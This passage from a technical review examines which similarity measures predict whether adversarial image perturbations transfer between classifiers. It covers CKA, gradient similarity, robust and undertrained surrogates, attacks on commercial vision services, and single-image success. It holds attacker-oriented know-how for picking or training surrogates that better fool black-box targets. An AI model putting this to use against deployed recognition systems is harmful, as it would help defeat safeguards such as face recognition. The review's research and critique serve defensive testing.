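**Transfer can be weak even when CKA is high.** In the first example, x₂ is 0 in every test image, so the two features are identical on those images and CKA is exactly 1. But the surrogate's gradient is (1, 0), while the target's is (1, 10). The best attack on the surrogate puts the whole budget into x₁ and raises the target's output by ε. The best attack on the target puts most of the budget into x₂ and raises the output by √101·ε, or about 10ε. The transferred attack therefore achieves only about a tenth of the possible increase.

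CKA fails here because the test images never vary in the direction that an attacker could exploit. With different test images, in which x₂ varied as much as x₁ and independently of it, CKA for the same two networks would fall from 1 to about 0.01.

Reversing the roles shows a limitation of gradient similarity as well. If x₁ + 10x₂ is the surrogate and x₁ is the target, R is still 0.10, because cosine is symmetric. With a limit on total length, the attack again achieves a tenth of the maximum effect. With a separate limit of ε on each pixel, however, the attacker raises both x₁ and x₂ by the full ε, so the attack on x₁ achieves the maximum effect. With the original roles, the per-pixel attack achieves only one eleventh of the maximum. Under the kind of budget that most studies use, a surrogate that responds to many pixels can therefore be much more useful than one would expect from its cosine.

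In the second example, CKA is low but the attack transfers fully. Across the test images, x₁ and x₃ vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The target's second feature has 20 times the spread of the first, so it contributes 20² = 400 times as much to the dot products between images. It therefore dominates the target's table YYᵀ, and CKA falls to about 1/400. The attack still transfers because the head doesn't use that feature, so the target's output depends only on x₁, exactly as the surrogate's does.

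If an attacker used the network with two features as the surrogate and relied only on feature distance, the attack would not transfer. Moving x₃ by one unit shifts the features 20 times as far as moving x₁ by one unit, so under a limit on the perturbation's total length, the attack would change only x₃, which doesn't affect the other network's output. An attacker who knew the surrogate's head would see that only x₁ matters. The same pair of networks can therefore give full transfer or none, depending on which network is the surrogate and whether the attack uses its head.

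### The same errors in real networks

Many features in real images tend to occur together. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the examples of eyes and ears, or wings and cockpits. A network that detects animals by their eyes and another that detects them by their ears will respond to the same photographs. CKA will rate the two networks as similar, but a perturbation that hides the eyes from the first may not affect the second.

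The accompanying paper, *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (2022), finds that such correlations make the usual scores overestimate similarity considerably. It constructs images that isolate the features one network uses, then compares networks on those images, which is a practical version of letting x₂ vary in the first example. Measured this way, networks with different architectures were much less similar than researchers had thought, but they became more similar when training made them more robust.

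CKA can also miss differences that are present in the test images. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues discuss earlier evidence that removing the directions in which features vary least can greatly reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained on those features while hardly changing CKA. That evidence comes from *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), which suggests that CKA's insensitivity to moderate differences may be why it tracks errors on unfamiliar kinds of data poorly. The problem could be worse for adversarial examples, since an attacker can push features in directions that ordinary photographs seldom use.

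Davari and colleagues also prove that the opposite error can be very large, with CKA scoring two sets of features as dissimilar even though the network's outputs are the same. They start with two identical sets and, in the second, move the features of some images a distance c in one direction. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction, the move doesn't change the network's outputs. CKA still falls as c grows, usually to a very low value, even when only one image is moved. With 10,000 test images, 2,048 features and a moved image whose original features were of typical length, their formula gives a limit below 0.005, although the other 9,999 images have identical features in both sets.

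The researchers then altered real networks to raise or lower CKA at will, with little change in what the networks did. Random noise can have a similar effect by accident. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical sets of features lowers CKA.

Training two networks to have different features does not necessarily give them different weaknesses. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models whose features were made dissimilar by training them to have low CKA with one another. The gradients of their task loss and their outputs still stayed much the same. In image classifiers, the same kind of training did make the gradients differ.

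Replacing CKA with another measure of feature similarity may not help. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of dozens of such measures, reports that none was consistently best at tracking how similarly networks behave.

This makes CKA a risky basis for security testing. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose that organisations test a model before release with attacks from at least one surrogate with high CKA to it and at least one with low CKA. They suggest thresholds of about 0.55 for high and 0.35 for low, since most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 with each other. Using varied surrogates is sensible, because no single one covers every weakness. But the proposal assumes that networks with higher CKA share more adversarial examples, which the examples above show is not always true. An organisation testing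 its own model has the weights, so it could compute gradient similarity instead, which Demontis and colleagues note is very quick because it requires no simulated attacks.

### What if the attacker changes the features directly?

Most of the attacks covered so far change the image. A representation-space attack instead directly perturbs a network's internal activations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that changes to the input can transfer between networks, but changes to activations generally transfer only if the two networks use closely matching coordinates for their features.

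They begin with two networks that give the same output for every image. The first has features φ(x) and a linear head w, so its output is w·φ(x). The second has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and a head Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The head undoes whatever the matrix did to the features:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

If the attacker changes the image from x to x + δ, both outputs become w·φ(x + δ). The attack therefore has the same effect on both networks, no matter how different their features look.

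Now suppose that the attacker adds a perturbation d to the features instead. The first network's output changes by w·d. If the attacker adds the same d to the second network's features, its output changes by

(Qᵀw) · d = w · (Qd)

The two effects are equal only if w·(Qd) = w·d, and we have no reason to expect this for an arbitrary Q. The perturbation was designed to change particular features of the first network, for example to raise feature 7, but feature 7 of the second network represents something else.

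Gupta and colleagues work out how much of the effect survives if Q is a random rotation or reflection. The best perturbation of a given length against the first network points along w. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw, two directions that are unrelated when Q is random. On average this share is zero, because it is as likely to be negative as positive. Half the time, the perturbation pushes the second network's output the wrong way for the attacker. Ignoring the sign, the average share is about

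√( 2 / (πH) )

where H is the number of features. For the 512 features that a ResNet-18 passes to its head, this is 0.035, or 3.5% of the original effect. Larger shares are extremely rare. By the researchers' formula, the chance that the size of the effect exceeds 20% of the original is less than one in 10,000.

If the features of two networks differ only by a rotation, their CKA is exactly 1, because CKA ignores rotation. The score therefore cannot show whether a representation-space attack will transfer between them. That requires comparing the features one by one, in the order each network stores them.

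To see whether real classifiers behave this way, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The networks differed only in their random seeds and reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers computed a single perturbation intended to make the networks assign 20 images of one class to a particular wrong class. They optimised it on one, three, five or seven networks at once, then tested it on networks left out of the optimisation. They added the perturbation either to the images or to the activations at one of four layers.

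Perturbations added to the images succeeded about as often on new networks as on the ones used to compute them, or slightly less often. Perturbations added to the activations worked on the original networks but were much less successful on new ones. Neither using more networks in the optimisation nor allowing a larger perturbation seemed to improve transfer, although a larger perturbation did make the attack stronger on the original networks. Attacks on the first layer occasionally transferred to some extent, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks' features have not yet diverged as much there.

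The image perturbations in this experiment may have been easy to see. The researchers set limits of 0.25 to 1.0 on the change to each pixel value. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was about 64/255, eight times the common budget of 8/255. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the two kinds of attack differ than of how often subtle image changes transfer. The mathematical model is also simplified. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, and two networks with different training never compute exactly the same function.

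None of this refutes the feature-based attacks of Naseer and colleagues, Zhang, Li and colleagues, or Pulfer and colleagues. In Gupta and colleagues' terms, those are attacks on the input, because they use the surrogate's features only to choose a change to the image. The target receives an ordinary image file and computes its own features from it, so the attacker doesn't have to translate a perturbation from one network's coordinates into another's.

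Some of these attacks do not depend on how the surrogate's coordinates are rotated. Rotation preserves the distance and angle between two sets of features, so an attacker who maximised squared distance or minimised cosine similarity would have the same objective on a rotated copy of the surrogate and could arrive at the same image. *NAT* does depend on rotation, because it disturbs one neuron at a time and rotation mixes the neurons together.

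Stretching the features matters even when it leaves the network's output unchanged. In the example with x₃, the factor of 20 drew the feature-distance attack towards a pixel the head ignores.

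## Does measured similarity predict which attacks transfer?

Gradient similarity predicts fairly well which surrogates produce attacks that fool a target more often, at least when the surrogates share an architecture and a task. The evidence that feature similarity predicts transfer is much weaker, and the results of one direct test on ImageNet backbones show the opposite of what its researchers concluded. Predicting whether a particular image will fool a particular target is much harder than predicting an average success rate.

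### Five ImageNet backbones

In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict an attack's success from features alone, without the models' weights or any details of the attack. They started from Chen and Liu's theory that attacks transfer between models that have learned the same surface of natural images. If the theory is right, shared features should indicate that an attack is likely to transfer.

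The researchers took five public ImageNet backbones with different architectures, froze them, and trained new heads for three datasets. SI-Score shows objects from ImageNet's classes pasted onto various backgrounds, Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing, and RESISC45 contains aerial views of 45 kinds of scene. On each dataset, each model served as the surrogate for FGSM attacks at 8/255 on the other four, which gives 20 ordered pairs of models per dataset and 60 combinations in total.

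They compared the features of each pair in four steps:

1. Run the same images through both backbones.
2. Draw a two-dimensional map of the surrogate's features with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep images with similar features close together.
3. Place the target's features on the same map, adding zeros to the shorter lists so that every list has 2,048 numbers.
4. Measure how far apart the two clouds of points lie.

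For the last step they used the Hausdorff distance. Every point in one cloud has a nearest point in the other, and H is the largest of these nearest distances, checked in both directions and divided by the diagonal of the map. For clouds A and B,

H = max( max over a of min over b of ‖a − b‖, max over b of min over a of ‖a − b‖ ) / diagonal

H is 0 if the clouds coincide and approaches 1 if they lie at opposite ends of the map.

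Dale and colleagues report a correlation of −0.56 between H and the target's accuracy under attack, and conclude that attacks succeed more often when features are similar. The negative correlation implies the reverse, because similar features (small H) went with high accuracy and, as the paper explains, lower accuracy means a more successful attack. The mistake appears in the caption to the main graph, which describes high accuracy as a successful attack. The 53 complete results in the appendix give a correlation of −0.57, so the minus sign is not a misprint.

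This does not show that similar features protect a target, though. Nearly all of the correlation comes from differences between the datasets:

| Dataset | Average H | Average accuracy under attack | Correlation within the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-Score | 0.27 | 92.5% | +0.39 |
| RESISC45 | 0.46 | 71.8% | +0.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.69 | 36.5% | −0.14 |

Results on Fashion-MNIST happen to have large distances and low accuracy, while those on SI-Score have small distances and high accuracy. Pooling the datasets produces a clear downward slope, although there is little sign of one within any single dataset. The correlation on SI-Score has the sign expected from the theory, but it is based on 17 results and could easily be due to chance.

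The datasets also differ in how accurate the models were before the attack. When adversarial examples made with the ResNet were given to the MobileNet, its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on SI-Score, 11 on Fashion-MNIST and 7 on RESISC45. Its accuracy before the attack must have been roughly 99%, 90% and 80%, respectively. The drop in accuracy would therefore have been a better measure of success.

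Some results depend almost entirely on the target. On Fashion-MNIST, both Inception networks had an accuracy of 10% or less under attack from every surrogate, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. H ranged from 0.58 to 0.96 across these attacks and made no visible difference.

Swapping the surrogate and the target could also change the result greatly. On Fashion-MNIST, with the ResNet as surrogate and the MobileNet as target, H was 0.12 and the target kept 79% accuracy. With the roles swapped, H was 0.91 and the target kept 25%. H can change this much because each surrogate's features produce a different map.

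### Problems with comparing clouds of points

The Hausdorff distance ignores which image each point represents, so two networks could arrange the same photographs in completely different ways and still have an H of 0 if their clouds cover the same area. Dale and colleagues also tried Procrustes analysis, which matches the maps image by image after shifting, rotating and rescaling them. In all 12 comparisons with the ResNet, the disparity was at least 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. They treat this as a failure of the method, but it could equally mean that the maps had little in common.

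They also acknowledge that H is too sensitive to outliers, since a single stray point can determine its value. A third measure, the bottleneck distance, compares how points cluster at different scales. The ResNet and the MobileNet differed most on the SI-Score dataset by this measure, but were most alike on it by H.

Placing both networks on one map also assumes that their features are in the same order, and Gupta and colleagues give no reason to expect this in their argument about coordinates. Padding the shorter feature list with zeros makes the two lists the same length but doesn't make their entries correspond.

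Even taken at face value, the relationship is loose, with a straight line explaining 32% of the variation in accuracy under attack. The paper also reports a calculation in which a single direction accounts for all the variation in the same data, which would require every point to lie on one straight line. Dale and colleagues suggest that FGSM's poor transfer and differences between the heads may have weakened the correlation. A stronger attack would be worth testing, but it would not fix the problem with how H compares features.

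### What is the evidence for choosing surrogates by CKA?

CKA avoids two of these problems because it compares the two networks' features on the same images, and the order of the features doesn't affect the result. Cox and Bunzel propose choosing test surrogates with high and low CKA, but their proposal includes no experiments. As evidence that CKA can estimate the success of black-box attacks, they cite an earlier paper by Klause and Bunzel, *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

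Cox and Bunzel argue that nobody can test every possible surrogate, and that two surrogates that find the same weaknesses are less useful than two that find different ones. They recommend using more than two surrogates, preferably at least five, and then estimating the overall risk with a regression. They do not fit such a regression or check its predictions on new models.

Their threshold for high similarity, 0.55, may also be too strict in practice. It is well above the median of about 0.45 they report for convolutional networks, so it would exclude most available surrogates. They do say that organisations should adjust the thresholds through their own experiments.

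If CKA predicts transfer poorly, a low score does not guarantee that a surrogate exposes different weaknesses. A fair test of CKA would fix the target and the dataset, rank many surrogates by CKA, and check whether the ranking matches their attack success rates. Pooling several datasets could produce a misleading correlation in either direction, as it did for Dale and colleagues.

### Gradient similarity and smoothness

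Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether gradient similarity predicts transfer. They trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The surrogates for each dataset differed only in how they were trained. They then calculated how well each property of a surrogate predicted its success rate, separately for four targets and three perturbation budgets on each dataset.

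| Property of the surrogate | Correlation with success, CIFAR-10 | Correlation with success, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the target | 0.59 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Smoothness | 0.42 to 0.77 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Attack's success on the surrogate itself | −0.03 to 0.20 | −0.16 to 0.15 |
| Surrogate's accuracy | −0.26 to 0.29 | −0.20 to 0.22 |

Gradient similarity and smoothness together explained 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer success. The surrogate's accuracy and the attack's success against it explained very little, partly because the researchers chose only surrogates that were accurate and easy to fool.

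As the perturbation budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255 against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, gradient similarity's correlation with transfer fell from 0.91 to 0.76, while smoothness's correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.75. Gradients can change more within a larger budget, so smoothness matters more. On ImageNette, the correlation for gradient similarity fell less consistently.

These correlations are strong, but they come only from comparing different ways to train one architecture for the target's own task. They don't show whether gradient similarity would help an attacker choose between VGG-16 and DenseNet-169, or whether it would predict how well attacks made with an ImageNet network transfer to an X-ray classifier.

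Similarity predicted transfer less reliably when the targets' training changed too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained VGG-16 targets on CIFAR-10 with four common techniques. Cutout blanks out part of each image, CutMix pastes in part of another image, Mixup blends two images, and label smoothing makes the labels slightly uncertain. For each target, the next table compares an ordinary surrogate with one trained with the same technique as the target.

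| Target's training | Gradient similarity, ordinary surrogate | Gradient similarity, matching surrogate | Attack success, ordinary surrogate | Attack success, matching surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 0.135 | 0.140 | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| CutMix | 0.056 | 0.064 | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.160 | 69.3% | 54.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 0.022 | 72.3% | 46.7% |

The matching surrogate always had higher gradient similarity to the target than the ordinary surrogate, but in three of the four cases its attacks were much less successful. With Mixup, its similarity was four times as high, but its success rate was 15 percentage points lower. Gradient similarity was also a poor predictor of which targets a given surrogate would fool more often. The ordinary surrogate's similarity to the label-smoothing target was about a tenth of its similarity to the Cutout target, yet its attacks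 fooled the two almost equally often.

CutMix and Mixup mostly made CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, which could explain their results. Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother, so a loss of smoothness cannot explain its result. The matching surrogate should have done better by both measures, but its success rate was 26 points lower. Two properties that explain most of the variation against ordinary targets can therefore fail to predict success against targets trained differently, even when the images and the task stay the same.

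### Slightly robust surrogates

An attacker who can train or fine-tune a surrogate can gain more by making it smoother than by copying the target. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' ImageNette experiments, training a ResNet-50 to resist small perturbations made it a much better surrogate. The table shows the share of attacks at 8/255 that fooled each target.

| Surrogate's training | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
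|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Strong CutMix | 8.9% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Slightly robust | 52.1% | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| SAM | 58.7% | 72.8% | 42.3% |
| SAM with a penalty on steep outputs | 76.6% | 93.6% | 73.1% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights that still give a low loss after a small change to them, and it tended to increase the surrogate's gradient similarity to other models. A penalty on outputs that change steeply with the pixels made the surrogate smoother. Combining SAM with this penalty worked better than using either one alone. Strong CutMix made the surrogate worse, although developers use such techniques to make classifiers more accurate, so a more accurate public network can be a worse surrogate.

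A slightly robust surrogate did not always help. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, it lowered success against DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 65.3%. At 8/255, success was about the same as with an ordinary surrogate. This fits the correlations, since smoothness matters less when the attack can change the image only slightly.

Copying the target's training helped when the target was robust. Against a VGG-16 trained to resist perturbations of 0.05, attacks from an ordinary surrogate succeeded 22.5% of the time, while attacks from a surrogate trained the same way as the target succeeded 69.6% of the time. An attacker would benefit from knowing whether the target is robust, even if knowing about Mixup or label smoothing would not help.

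### Undertrained surrogates

Stopping the surrogate's training early can have a similar effect. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved a copy of each surrogate after every pass through the training images, then used the copies to attack fully trained targets with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The next table shows the targets' accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the surrogate was a ResNet-18. The TAP attack pushes features away from their original values.

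| Attack | Target | Fully trained surrogate | Best undertrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-18 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| MI-FGSM | GoogLeNet | 26.6% | 5.6% |
| TAP | ResNet-18 | 22.8% | 13.4% |
| TAP | GoogLeNet | 28.0% | 17.2% |

In a test between two ResNet-18s, the best copies had been trained for 20 to 40 passes through the data, while the final models had completed at least 80. For every attack except TAP, the same copy was best against every target network, so an attacker could find it using other models, without querying the real target.

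In these results, gradient similarity did not always predict transfer. Both rose sharply after the 30th pass, when the researchers reduced the training step size. Transfer later worsened again, but in many cases gradient similarity hardly fell. An attacker who relied on similarity alone might have chosen a later, less useful copy of the model.

The missing factor appears to be curvature, the opposite of smoothness. Curvature was lowest near the best stopping point for every architecture except MobileNetV2, which also gained least from early stopping. Miller and Vosoughi combined gradient similarity and curvature in a regression that explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy. The regression also had a separate constant for each surrogate architecture, so some of that 68% comes from differences between those architectures.

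The effect was smaller for ImageNet networks. Stopping early lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 17.1% to 5.3% when DenseNet-121 was the surrogate, but it lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy only from 24.1% to 18.3% when ResNet-18 was the surrogate. It made little difference when MobileNetV2 was the surrogate.

Miller and Vosoughi conclude that defenders should no longer treat a surrogate with the target's architecture and training as the worst case, because an undertrained network of another architecture can do more damage. This was true on CIFAR-10, but their ImageNet results support it less. Architectural similarity still mattered a lot on ImageNet, where an undertrained surrogate of a different architecture beat the fully trained surrogate of the target's architecture for only one of the five targets, SENet-18.

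Early stopping also didn't help when the models were robustly trained. It is of little use to an attacker who downloads a finished network, since public collections usually provide only the final weights.

### Commercial vision services

In the lab, researchers can measure the target's gradients, but real attackers have to guess which surrogate is most similar. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested one obvious guess, that a surrogate pretrained on all of ImageNet resembles a commercial service more closely than one trained on a few thousand images, since the service has probably learned from a very large collection of photographs.

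The researchers trained ResNet surrogates to recognise ten ImageNet classes from about 500 photographs each. Some surrogates started from ImageNet weights and others from random ones. The researchers also varied the attack and how they prepared the training images, which gave 180 settings in total. They sent the attacked images to Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, and used regression to separate the effect of each choice.

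Pretraining made the surrogates about 5 percentage points more accurate. With pretrained surrogates, the services missed the correct label 1.8 points less often but gave the surrogate's wrong label 2.0 points more often. If pretraining had simply made the surrogates more or less similar to the services, both rates should have moved in the same direction. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of success depend on different things. Giving the same wrong label requires a shift towards a particular class, and better features may help to find that direction. Missing the correct label depends more on where the decision boundaries lie around the image.

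Part of the difference may come from how the researchers trained the surrogates rather than from pretraining itself, because they adjusted only the last layer of the pretrained ones. In a second task, classifying photographs of people as male or female, they fine-tuned the whole pretrained network, and pretraining raised success by 1.9 points for photographs of women and 1.3 points for photographs of men.

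The targeted service accounted for 65% of the variation in how often the correct label went missing, and the choice of attack algorithm accounted for another 24%. Pretraining and the preparation of the training images together accounted for about 1%.

The total size of the perturbation across all pixels also mattered. Its correlation with missed labels was above 0.8. To test this further, the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 (about 26/255), drawing new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. The next table compares these random patterns with the average over all the ordinary settings.

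| Service | Correct label missed, average of ordinary settings | Correct label missed, random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% |

On every service, the random patterns did better than the average attack, even though they used no gradients. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the ordinary attacks make their perturbations as small as possible. But much of the damage on these services evidently came from disturbing the image heavily, which hardly requires a similar surrogate.

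Even closely related surrogates gave different results. Among pretrained VGG networks, which differ mainly in depth, VGG-16 caused the services to miss the correct label about 8 percentage points more often than VGG-11, VGG-13 or VGG-19. The researchers conclude that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error. They found no consistent benefit from robust training or from altering the training images, whereas Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that slight robustness helped and strong alterations hurt. Zhang, Hu and colleagues may have seen these effects because they varied the strength of each technique, while testing a single setting could miss them.

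### Predicting a single image

All these results are averages over many images. A success rate of 80% is excellent for an attacker who can upload thousands of pictures, but not for someone who has one chance to get past an airport face-recognition camera. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) use this example to argue that researchers have exaggerated the threat. They tested whether an attacker could know beforehand that a particular image would work.

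The researchers gave the attacker almost every advantage by using a surrogate and 100 targets that had the same architecture, training method and training images, and differed only in their random starting weights. For each original image, they made 100 adversarial versions and counted how many targets each one fooled.

| Experiment | Average share of targets fooled | Typical variation between versions of one image | Variation across all adversarial images |
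|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8% | 2 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, with VGG-19 networks | 36% | 19 points | 45 points |

The variation is the standard deviation of the share of targets fooled. On MNIST, versions of the same digit were about equally successful, so most of the variation came from which digit the attacker started with. On CIFAR-10, the choice of photograph still mattered a lot, but two versions of the same photograph could also have very different chances of success.

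In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Katzir and Elovici used two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. When they tested matching adversarial images from both against the 100 targets, the results agreed 80% of the time for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted ones. Most of this agreement came from images that fooled no target, and without those images, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. These lower figures probably measure how many successes the two surrogates had in common, because two unrelated sets of outcomes with the same success rate would agree at least half the time.

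An average similarity score could not have revealed this. The two surrogates had the same architecture, data and training method, so they would score about equally similar to the targets on any reasonable measure. But the boundary between two classes can still fall on opposite sides of a particular image in two such networks.

An attacker who can train models the same way as the target can estimate whether a single image will fool it, even without the target's weights. Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting a single image's success without those weights is "practically impossible", but their evidence only rules out predicting it with certainty. Suppose the attacker trains 100 such models and an image fools 90 of them. The target is effectively one more model of the same kind, so the image has roughly a 90% chance of fooling it too. The attacker could make many images and submit only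 the one that fools the most models.

Their attack also makes success harder to predict than necessary. It is a version of HopSkipJump, which looks for images very close to the surrogate's decision boundary. Such an image can fail if the target's boundary is even slightly different. An attacker could use the rest of the perturbation budget to push the image further across the boundary, which should make it less sensitive to small differences between networks.

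Testing images on other models is less informative if those models are unlike the target. In their last experiment, Katzir and Elovici tested the MNIST images on 100 random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. On average the images fooled 74% of the forests, compared with 8% of the neural networks. The correlation between an image's success on the two groups was only 0.24, so an attacker who tested the images on neural networks would have learned little about which ones would fool a forest.
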